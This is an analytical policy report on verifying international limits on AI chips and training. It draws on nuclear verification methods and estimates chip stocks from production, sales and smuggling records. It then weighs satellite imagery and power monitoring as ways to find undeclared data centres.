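When records are missing or suspect, inspectors can sometimes estimate past production from physical traces at the plant. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed two ways of doing this. He had in mind North Korea, and also the established nuclear powers, which might one day have to account for what they had made. He would first check whether the plant's operating records of fuel, heat, electricity and uranium purchases agree with each other. But he warned that people who know a plant well could invent a consistent false history and alter computer files without leaving any sign.

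The next step is to examine the reactor. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons, at about one gram per megawatt-day of operation. Some neutrons instead strike the core's graphite or steel, which stays in place for the reactor's whole life, and turn tiny impurities of calcium and nickel into calcium-41 and nickel-59. These isotopes decay so slowly that almost all of them remain decades later, so the amount reflects the total number of neutrons that passed through. Inspectors would take samples at several dozen points and put the measurements into a computer model of the core, which could estimate how much plutonium the reactor had made to within about 10 per cent.

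Whether an uncertainty of 10 per cent is acceptable depends on the size of the programme. For a small reactor that has made 100 kilograms of plutonium, it is 10 kilograms, or about one bomb. For a programme that has made 100 tonnes, it is 10 tonnes, or more than a thousand bombs. The method also cannot distinguish neutrons that made plutonium from those that made tritium, another weapon material, so it tests the two declared amounts together.

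For enriched uranium, Fetter would examine the waste, known as tails. A tonne of tails could be left over from making 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel, so its weight is weak evidence of which was made. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 is better evidence, because it differs by 10 to 12 per cent between the two cases. But the ratio varies by about as much in natural ore, so inspectors would need to know where the uranium came from. A cheater could also hide the tails from weapons-grade production, though concealing a tenth of American production would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes of metal.

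Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's paper *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* argues that such methods can estimate past production even without a declaration. UNIDIR is more cautious. It reports successful demonstrations on graphite reactors, but sees the technique as a consistency check that is unlikely to establish how much was produced on its own. Nuclear archaeology can partly replace missing records, but it doesn't help inspectors find a secret plant, because they can only sample reactors they already know about.

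### Deferred verification

A nuclear-armed state will not let foreign inspectors weigh the plutonium in its working weapons. Pavel Podvig and Joseph Rodgers, who wrote the UNIDIR study, propose to accept the state's figure for that material at first and check it as the weapons are dismantled. They divide the nuclear complex into a closed segment, with the weapons and their parts, and an open segment with everything else. The procedure then runs as follows:

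1. A treaty bans new production for weapons, and all plants able to produce the material go into the open segment, where inspectors monitor them.
2. The state declares how much material it has altogether and exactly how much is in the closed segment. It can be exact because it knows the content of each weapon, probably to the gram.
3. Inspectors check the open segment by the usual means, with measurements, old records, nuclear archaeology and searches for secret sites. They stay out of the closed segment, except perhaps to confirm that it contains no production plant.
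4. Nothing more may enter the closed segment. When material leaves, the state first converts it into a form that gives away no weapon secrets, and inspectors measure it.
5. When the segment is empty, inspectors go in. The removals should add up to the figure declared in step 2.

For example, a state might declare 60 tonnes of weapons material and remove 5 tonnes every two years. After ten years, inspectors would have measured 25 tonnes. They would know that the state had 25 tonnes less for weapons, provided that no secret plant had made more, but not yet whether 35 or 40 tonnes remained. A removal quota and a halt in production are enough to establish that reduction, and the initial declaration adds a total that the state must eventually account for.

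The weak point is that a state could declare too little material. Podvig and Rodgers answer that the material balance in the open segment should reveal any large gap between what the state produced and what it declares. They also argue that a state gains little by hiding material in a segment it must eventually open. The second argument is less convincing, because the state could move the extra material to a secret site before the segment is opened. It could also stop disarming partway and keep its remaining weapons permanently, so the final comparison would never take place.

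For computing power, the closed segment might contain military data centres that no rival may enter. The state would declare how many chips these centres hold, add no more, and hand over each retired chip for inspection and destruction. A cryptographic seal on the original declaration could stop the state from revising the figure later. The wait would probably be shorter than for plutonium, because operators tend to replace chips within several years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands.

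Unlike plutonium in a sealed store, chips in a closed data centre can be used to train models every day. A closed segment of 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about seven hours. Deferred verification could therefore support a limit on how many chips a state holds, but under a training ban the closed segment would have to be too small for significant training, or inspectors would need another way to monitor its use.

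### What carries over to chips

Baker is optimistic that the main foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, if engineers and governments prepare. Engineers would have to develop ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, at an acceptable price. Governments would have to set up a first, incomplete inspection system that they could strengthen quickly once they wanted to. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

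The nuclear record behind this is good but limited. In each field Baker examined, the strongest system had no known major failure. But few, if any, serious attempts to cheat are known, and a successful one might have gone undetected. The failures Baker describes came from weaker systems, especially one that monitored declared sites but missed secret ones.

In some ways, chips at known sites are easier to account for than nuclear material. Inspectors can count chips one by one, whereas their measurements of plutonium in solution or in waste have some error. Chips also have serial numbers, as did the missiles that American and Soviet inspectors tracked by number. A complete list of serial numbers makes it harder to show the same chip at two sites.

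SALT II covered fewer than 5,000 launchers and bombers on both sides together, while Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A stray crate of chips is as hard to find as a warhead but far less dangerous. Fetter mentions the common view that a handful of warheads would give a cheater enormous advantages in a disarmed world. A large training run, by contrast, requires thousands of chips. An AI agreement can therefore tolerate a larger error in the count than nuclear disarmament could, as long as the missing chips stay scattered.

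Nuclear archaeology has no close counterpart for AI chips. A reactor core keeps a physical record of the neutrons that passed through it, but as far as anyone has shown, a chip that spent a year training a forbidden model looks the same as one that spent it answering customers' questions. Logs and electricity bills may survive, but a party can falsify them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that nothing comparable can yet detect the harm an AI system might do. This is a serious objection to treaties about what models can do, but a weaker one to a limit on chips, because an inspector can count and test chips by hand.

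Chips are harder to judge than missiles because they have civilian uses, though they are not much harder to judge than uranium. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and the IAEA has dealt with that ambiguity for decades. Its inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by testing a sample's composition, but no sample from a chip would show whether its owner intends to use it for training.

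An error in the first count matters less each year while factories keep making faster chips, because any hidden stock becomes a smaller share of the world's computing power. If the agreement also halts production, the hidden chips remain among the best in existence until they break down. Better algorithms could also let them train stronger models than they could when the owner hid them.

Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium because they were made more recently. Much of the American plutonium discrepancy dates from the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s, and most of the people who could have explained it are dead. Nearly all the chips that matter for large training runs have been made since 2020, in a handful of factories. They sold for high prices, so the companies that made and bought them have had strong reason to keep the invoices.

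## Estimating the number of chips from production and sales records

With those invoices and the factories' own logs, analysts can estimate how many chips a country has without relying on its declaration. This *independent estimate* is a range. Suppose analysts put a country's stock at 2,300,000 H100-equivalents and are fairly sure that the true figure lies between 2,000,000 and 2,700,000. The country declares 2,000,000, and inspectors find all of them. The hidden remainder is then at most 700,000, so a 50 per cent cut to the declared stock would cut the true total by at least 37 per cent. This calculation depends only on the top of the range. If the country instead declared 1,500,000, which is below the bottom of the range, it would have at least 500,000 more to explain.

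### A material balance for chips

The material balance that nuclear inspectors use works for chips too:

expected stock = made + received − shipped out − failed − scrapped

"Made" covers chips the country's factories have finished, and "received" covers chips that came from abroad, legally or not. To get an upper bound on the number of hidden chips, analysts subtract the number inspectors have verified from the highest plausible expected stock.

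The safest method is to draw up a separate balance for each chip model, in physical chips, and convert to H100-equivalents at the end. Factories and inspectors count physical chips, and sources can give different speeds for the same chip. Figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data.

The balance covers a territory, so chips that ByteDance rents in Malaysia belong in Malaysia's account. An agreement that limited what Chinese companies use, wherever the chips are, would need a separate account by user, which is harder to compile. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 anywhere between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

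### What each stage of production records

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, though many can buy and resell them. According to notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, most AI chips are made with versions of a single process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and probably only two or three plants support that process.

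| Stage | Useful record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | Number and location of the most advanced (EUV) machines | ASML, the only maker |
| Wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into processors | Wafers started and working processors obtained | Mostly TSMC, with about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors |
| High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor | Gigabytes shipped, and to whom | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
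| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | Finished chips, by model | Mainly TSMC |
| Chip sellers | Sales by model, date and customer | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Huawei and a few others |
| Server makers | Which chips went into which machine, and who bought it | Foxconn, Dell, Supermicro and others |
| Resellers and cloud companies | Final buyer and address | Many firms, some very small |

ASML's list of machines gives only a loose upper bound on the number of AI chips, because the same machines also make phone processors. Packaging logs come closest to a count of finished AI chips.

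Inspectors can check one production stage against another when separate companies supply parts in a fixed ratio. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so if the memory makers shipped 80 million gigabytes for H100s, at most a million H100s could have been made. If the packaging plants reported only 900,000, inspectors would look for the other 8 million gigabytes in warehouses, in scrap records or at another packaging plant. To keep those 100,000 chips out of the records, a cheat would need matching false records from companies in several countries.

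The companies also have to count in the same unit. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors outside China. Epoch AI worked out that he was counting pieces of silicon, two per chip, so the number of chips was three million.

Estimates of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips offer some evidence that early-stage records are useful. In January 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million chips, based largely on two large data centres and a guess at their share of the total. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had about 1.4 million. Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast 1.1 million for 2025 alone, which fits Amazon's figure well.

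After packaging, the records pass to more companies and become less reliable. Nvidia often sells to a server maker and then has to estimate who the final customer was. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data, about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year came from companies headquartered in Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that final customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76 per cent of the data-centre part of that revenue.

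Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a small example of a material balance with chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but this is unproven.

### What outsiders can learn from public records

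Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from published revenue because it does not have these companies' ledgers. It takes each quarter's revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated price per chip. This method gives totals of 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwells up to October 2025. Nvidia's own round figures were 4 million and 3 million.

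The two errors nearly cancel in the number of chips, which is about 2 per cent too low. They cancel less well in computing power, where Epoch's total is roughly 7 per cent too low if a Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100s. Much of the difficulty comes from uncertainty about prices, which an auditor with the invoices would know. Epoch assigns about $126 billion of revenue to H100s and H200s, which would buy 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

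Epoch could not trace 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips in its ownership data to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, although they call it chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei alone made about 1.25 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025, more than the 1.12 million attributed to China. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output was about 710,000 and Nvidia's official sales to China were about 400,000, for a total of 1.11 million. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* also cites a New York Times figure of 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Epoch's estimate of world sales, about 20 million H100-equivalents, is also close to the 20.2 million in the ownership data.

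The unit matters in a search because the same amount of computing power can come from very different numbers of chips. A million H100-equivalents without a known owner could be 400,000 Blackwells or nearly four million of the Siyuan 590 chips made for the Chinese company Cambricon.

Epoch AI also estimated who owns the chips rather than tracing the chips themselves. Nvidia says that roughly half its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI divides this among them using analysts' estimates, such as 21 per cent of the revenue for Microsoft, and checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the total, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not give the countries where the chips are located. These data are therefore a poor substitute for a national balance.

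The method works better for companies that publish more. CoreWeave, a publicly traded cloud company, disclosed that it had 250,000 processors and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100-equivalents a year later. A separate calculation from its power capacity gives 734,000, about 6 per cent less.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category until April 15, which inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate of computing power with no known owner is also about a million H100-equivalents, so this one error was about as large as the stock that inspectors might be looking for.

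The estimates leave out some chips. Epoch AI thinks the makers it doesn't cover, including Intel and several start-ups, account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but that share could still be well over a million H100-equivalents. The ownership figures also exclude Nvidia's unsold inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

They are also out of date. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* stops at December 2025 because the figures for early 2026 were not final. About half of the computing power in Epoch's sales data was sold in 2025. If sales in 2026 merely matched that, the total would grow by another 10 million H100-equivalents.

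### Smuggled chips

Sales records do not show smuggling, because they list the chips as sold to a legitimate buyer. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into mainland China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median figure would be about a third of China's computing power. Epoch combined two estimates, one of chips leaving legitimate channels and the other of chips on sale in China.

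To estimate how many chips left legitimate channels, Epoch collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged total is about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly 90% of that comes from Megaspeed and a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting estimate is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

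Scaling up from known cases depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch assumes between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, though a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60. If the known cases delivered 150,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent.

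The market estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result is 700,000 chips for the whole period, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Averaging the two estimates gives a narrower range than either one alone. This is reasonable if their errors are unrelated, but both rely on a fairly small body of investigative reporting, and five cases appear in both sets of evidence. A government that wanted a safe upper bound might prefer the market estimate's 2.3 million to the blended 1.6 million.

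Other published estimates provide less confirmation than they seem to, because they are not independent of Epoch's estimate or of each other. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, and Epoch borrowed parts of its own market model from that study. The newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents, but it started from the think tank's figure.

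Smuggled chips probably do not add to the world total, since somebody bought them from Nvidia first. Epoch AI assumes that none came out of the sales it credits to the largest buyers. If so, the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 would be about a fifth of the 3.36 million held by "other owners". The national balances have to count these chips in China rather than in the destination country on the invoice.

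### China's own production

Outside records are weakest for chips made in China. For Huawei, Epoch AI has to rely on other analysts, whose estimates differ widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips, the investment firm Bernstein estimated 700,000, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000. The Commerce figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Epoch chose about 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave the most detail. Epoch's range for the chips' combined computing power, 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, is much narrower than the range of its sources' estimates.

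Until recently Huawei depended on processors from TSMC and on imported memory, so foreign suppliers' records gave some idea of its output. Those records become less useful as Huawei moves to Chinese suppliers. ASML's records of EUV machines don't help much either, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make such chips with older equipment.

Cambricon is easier to track because it is listed in Shanghai and publishes an annual report. It made 127,673 units of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436, so about 10,000 should have gone into stock. The growth rates in the same report imply that in 2024 it sold roughly 14,000 more units than it made. The extra units seem more likely to have come from older stock. Epoch AI attributes the difference to small chips for other uses, but the production figure already covers every product. These quantities are tiny by industry standards, but they show that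 even published accounts are hard to balance without the opening stock.

Epoch's figures are enough to calculate a rough chip balance for China at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The illustrative calculation below treats the figures for official imports and Cambricon's output as exact.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Huawei, 2024–2025 | 580,000 | 710,000 | 860,000 |
| Made for Cambricon, 2024–2025 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
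| Received officially from Nvidia since 2022 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Received through smuggling | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Total before exports, failures and scrapping | 1,305,000 | 1,805,000 | 2,895,000 |

The high total is 1,090,000 above the central one, and smuggling accounts for 940,000 of that, so knowing Huawei's output exactly would lower the upper bound by only 150,000. Domestic production is likely to matter more in later years. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of the newer 910C in 2026, and that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips.

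### Could supplier audits measure the total?

In their AI Frontiers article on inspections inside laboratories, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja are more confident than these figures suggest. They argue that audits of the main suppliers would let the United States and China "confidently measure the number of chips that exist", but they give no error range. The leading producers would hand over their production and sales records, and inspectors would compare these with the declared computing power. Satellite images and electricity data would be an additional precaution.

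Their confidence seems justified for the number of chips ever made outside China. Epoch came within a few per cent of Nvidia's count using public information, and auditors with packaging logs, memory shipment records and serial numbers should do considerably better. But most of the records are in third countries. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so an agreement between the United States and China would not be enough to give auditors access.

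Inspectors could audit Chinese production in the same way if Beijing admitted them to SMIC and Huawei. But American inspectors would then be comparing one Chinese company's records with another's, and the Chinese government could influence both. They would lose much of the benefit of having suppliers in different countries.

Production and sales records are weaker evidence of how many chips still exist than of how many were made, because a manufacturer has no reason to know what became of a chip years after selling it. They are weakest as evidence of where the chips are. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the servers went to a real company that bought far more than it could store or use, and that brokers then sent most of them on to China. An audit of the manufacturer's sales would have found a customer for every server. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has an appendix on locating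 existing chips, which would combine supply-chain tracking with mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

The accuracy needed depends on the limit being verified. If audits measured the world's 20 million H100-equivalents to within 1 per cent, the total could still be off by up to 200,000. That error would hardly affect verification of a 50 per cent cut, but verifying a training ban would also require evidence that the missing chips are scattered.

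### How the errors add up

Suppose a country has made or received about 2,000,000 chips. Analysts might be unsure of production by 60,000, of smuggling and resale by 200,000, and of failures and scrapping by 140,000. If the errors are independent, they will partly offset each other, and the usual rule is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(60,000² + 200,000² + 140,000²) ≈ 250,000

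If all three errors go in the same direction, the total is 400,000. A government that wanted to hide chips could make this happen by under-reporting production, leaving out imports and exaggerating breakdowns. The simple sum is therefore a safer upper bound when the government might be cheating.

The uncertainty about losses grows as chips get older. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's chips typically last between three and six years. The next table shows how many of one million chips made in the same year would remain if either 3 or 10 per cent of those left failed or were scrapped each year. Both rates are invented, and the results are rounded.

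| Years since manufacture | Left at 3% a year | Left at 10% a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970,000 | 900,000 | 70,000 |
| 2 | 940,000 | 810,000 | 130,000 |
| 3 | 910,000 | 730,000 | 180,000 |
| 5 | 860,000 | 590,000 | 270,000 |

Resale also makes chips harder to count, because each sale creates another record that auditors must find. If they can trace 95 per cent of chips through any one sale, they can trace only about 86 per cent through three. Owners also retire chips that still work. To estimate CoreWeave's stock, Epoch AI had to assume that the company retired about half of its 17,000 older processors during 2023, but this assumption does not establish whether those processors were destroyed or resold.

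An inspector can avoid guessing at failure rates by subtracting only the losses that someone witnessed. Failures then can't make the upper bound too low, but the bound becomes unfair to an honest party. After five years at the 10 per cent rate, it would include about 410,000 dead chips for every million made.

For now the problem is fairly small, because about half of the world's AI computing power was less than a year old at the end of 2025. New sales keep the average age down. If an agreement halted production, the stock would steadily age, and the range would widen while the parties were relying on it for further cuts. Scher and colleagues' ban on destroying chips without oversight would prevent much of this widening.

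## Finding undeclared data centres through imagery, power use and people

A chip balance can show that 100,000 chips are unaccounted for, but not where they are. Some may be broken or abroad, and others may be running in an undeclared data centre. A rival would have to find the building first and then estimate how many chips are inside. Analysts are fairly good at estimating the contents of a data centre whose location they know, but there is much less evidence that they could find one that a government wanted to keep secret.

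### Estimating what a known site contains

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs cooling in proportion to its power. Much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, and uses the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. From this it calculates the power available to the computers, then divides by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, its analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow that converts to almost exactly the same figure.

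Epoch AI has been able to check its model's estimates against a site's true cooling capacity only twice, and both times the estimate was very close. Elsewhere it used weaker references, such as a calculation from a known number of chips, and its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference figure. Epoch tuned the model partly on the same data, so the model will probably be somewhat less accurate on unfamiliar sites. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. A site that appears to draw 100 megawatts could easily draw 75 or 130.

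Misidentified equipment causes larger errors. Epoch initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of chips.

The number of chips is harder to estimate than the power, because it depends on the model of chip. Epoch AI usually infers the model from what the owner was buying a few months earlier. Its *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts in September 2026, and projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. Each megawatt would then support about 2,300 H100-equivalents instead of 840. Outside observers could therefore miss most of the increase in computing power when an owner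 installs newer chips. They may also not know who uses the site. Epoch's guess for Omaha is Google DeepMind, which it marks as speculative.

Imagery is also useful for checking owners' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows two large sites. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from a plane showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, though the company had been offered permits for 15. After local complaints xAI dismantled the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. This was a small-scale check of a fixed ceiling, and it did not require knowing the initial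 number of turbines.

Overhead photographs can't show the chips, but the Federation of American Scientists suggests that images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the builders have planned. The study's results are more useful for judging how well known sites can be monitored than how well hidden ones can be found, because its author knew both addresses from the start. The study describes ordinary satellite photographs as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look like any other industrial building.

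### Searching for a site that nobody has declared

Epoch AI gets most of its leads on data centres from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media, then uses satellite images to confirm them. For example, after reading that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its staff searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft data centres they came across while looking for a Meta building in Ohio.

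Official documents can show a data centre's address and size. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests also watching job advertisements, requests for grid connections and water use. However, most of the official databases it lists are American, and investigators searching in China would have far fewer public records.

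Epoch AI had matched 15 per cent of computing power to known facilities as of November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch put the share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79. This is rapid progress for a small non-profit. The remainder is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The 96 sites now on its map average about 157 megawatts of computing power and are mostly in the United States, where companies, newspapers and neighbours talk about them. Epoch's success is therefore weak evidence that anyone could find a smaller site that a government keeps quiet.

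Better evidence for searching by satellite comes from a program that the AI researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). This is a very small test. A program that could recognise half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites, but if there were 20, a program that misses one large site in ten would still find them all 12 per cent of the time.

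They also give no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a nationwide search. If the program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false suspects. Inspectors could investigate that many addresses with better images and other records, but they could hardly investigate the 100,000 that a rate of one in ten would produce.

The result has a good physical explanation, which makes it more convincing than the sample size alone would. Data centres of 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, normally use cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, but the chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a fairly small building is therefore suspicious. A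 site a tenth as large can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

Electricity records provide a second signal. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than at night, while a data centre's load is high and nearly constant. A utility can hardly overlook a 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An intelligence agency could examine the sites above 10 megawatts one by one, but checking all those above 0.1 megawatts would take years. A foreign government can get reliable power figures only with the utility's help or by spying.

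*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising because computing equipment gives off heat that is difficult to mask. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects these images to show useful signs of activity, but leaves the question to future research.

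### Detection limits by size of site

The next table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the figure of 29,000 H100 chip-days for a 10²⁴ FLOP run. It applies to sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Chance of finding it | Time for a 10²⁴ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | High | 7 hours |
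| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Fairly high, mainly by satellite | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Low | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, or nothing | Very low | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that physical searches stop working for sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which they call the method's breaking point. Physical searches are therefore not good enough to enforce the strictest proposed training limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, because a site of 1,000 could exceed it within a month and would probably escape notice. They would work much better under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a site of 10,000 would need about eight years for a run of that size, and even one of 100,000 would need nearly ten months.

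The point at which a satellite search fails depends on a site's power and cooling. With the mix of chips that Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. The amount of computing power that can escape a satellite search will therefore keep growing as chips become more efficient, unless an agreement also stops new chips from reaching undeclared sites.

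The breaking point does not hold if a state actively conceals a site, so Koopmanschap and Barten allow for hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think the larger size would be difficult to hide, and suggest the roughly one million chips with no known owner as an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound excludes very little, since a site with a million H100-equivalents would be about as large as Colossus 2, the most powerful AI data centre that Epoch AI lists.

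Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data, by Clymer. That analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but a better-funded search might find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may already be able to. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that their range for concealed sites is very uncertain. Both caveats are reasonable, but they have opposite effects on a government's decision. Its own agencies may do better than the published research, while its rival may be better at hiding sites than the owners of those Clymer tested, who had no reason to hide anything.

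### How much a failed search should reassure anyone

A search that finds nothing is evidence that nothing is there, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find a hidden site. As an example with invented percentages, suppose a chip balance leaves 100,000 H100-equivalents unexplained. Analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that all of them are in one large hidden site, a 30 per cent chance that they are spread over many small ones, and a 40 per cent chance that they are broken or have left the country. A satellite search would have an 80 per cent chance of finding the large site if it existed, and no chance of finding the small ones.

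If the search finds nothing, the analysts multiply each starting probability by the chance of finding nothing in that case:

- one large site: 30 × 0.2 = 6
- many small sites: 30 × 1 = 30
- broken or abroad: 40 × 1 = 40

The results add up to 76, and dividing each by 76 gives the new probabilities.

| Where the missing chips are | Before the search | After it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One large hidden site | 30% | 8% |
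| Many small hidden sites | 30% | 39% |
| Broken or abroad | 40% | 53% |

The chance of a large hidden site has fallen by almost three quarters, but the expected hidden remainder has fallen only from 60,000 to about 47,000, because small sites have become more likely. Even a search certain to find any large site would reduce the remainder only to 43,000. The lower chance of a large site would be very good news under a training ban with a high threshold, where the main danger is one large cluster, but a party that wants to know the true size of a percentage cut has learned much less.

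Now suppose analysts also check electricity records, which would also reveal a large site 80 per cent of the time. If the two methods fail for unrelated reasons, both miss a site only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and the chance of a large hidden site drops to under 2 per cent when both find nothing. If they always miss the same sites, the second search adds nothing and the chance remains 8 per cent. If the electricity records would reveal 40 per cent of the sites that the satellite missed, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

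Koopmanschap and Barten treat imagery and power monitoring as independent, but the intermediate case of partial dependence seems more realistic. Some causes of failure do affect only one method. A cloudy week, for example, does not affect an electricity meter. But both signals get weaker as a site gets smaller, and a government that hid a site from satellites would presumably think about the electricity records too, and might even own the utility.

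Concealment matters even more than correlation here. The 80 per cent in this example has to be the chance of finding a site that someone is trying to hide, which nobody has measured. If that chance were 40 per cent, a satellite search that found nothing would leave a 20 per cent chance of a large hidden site.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and challenge inspections

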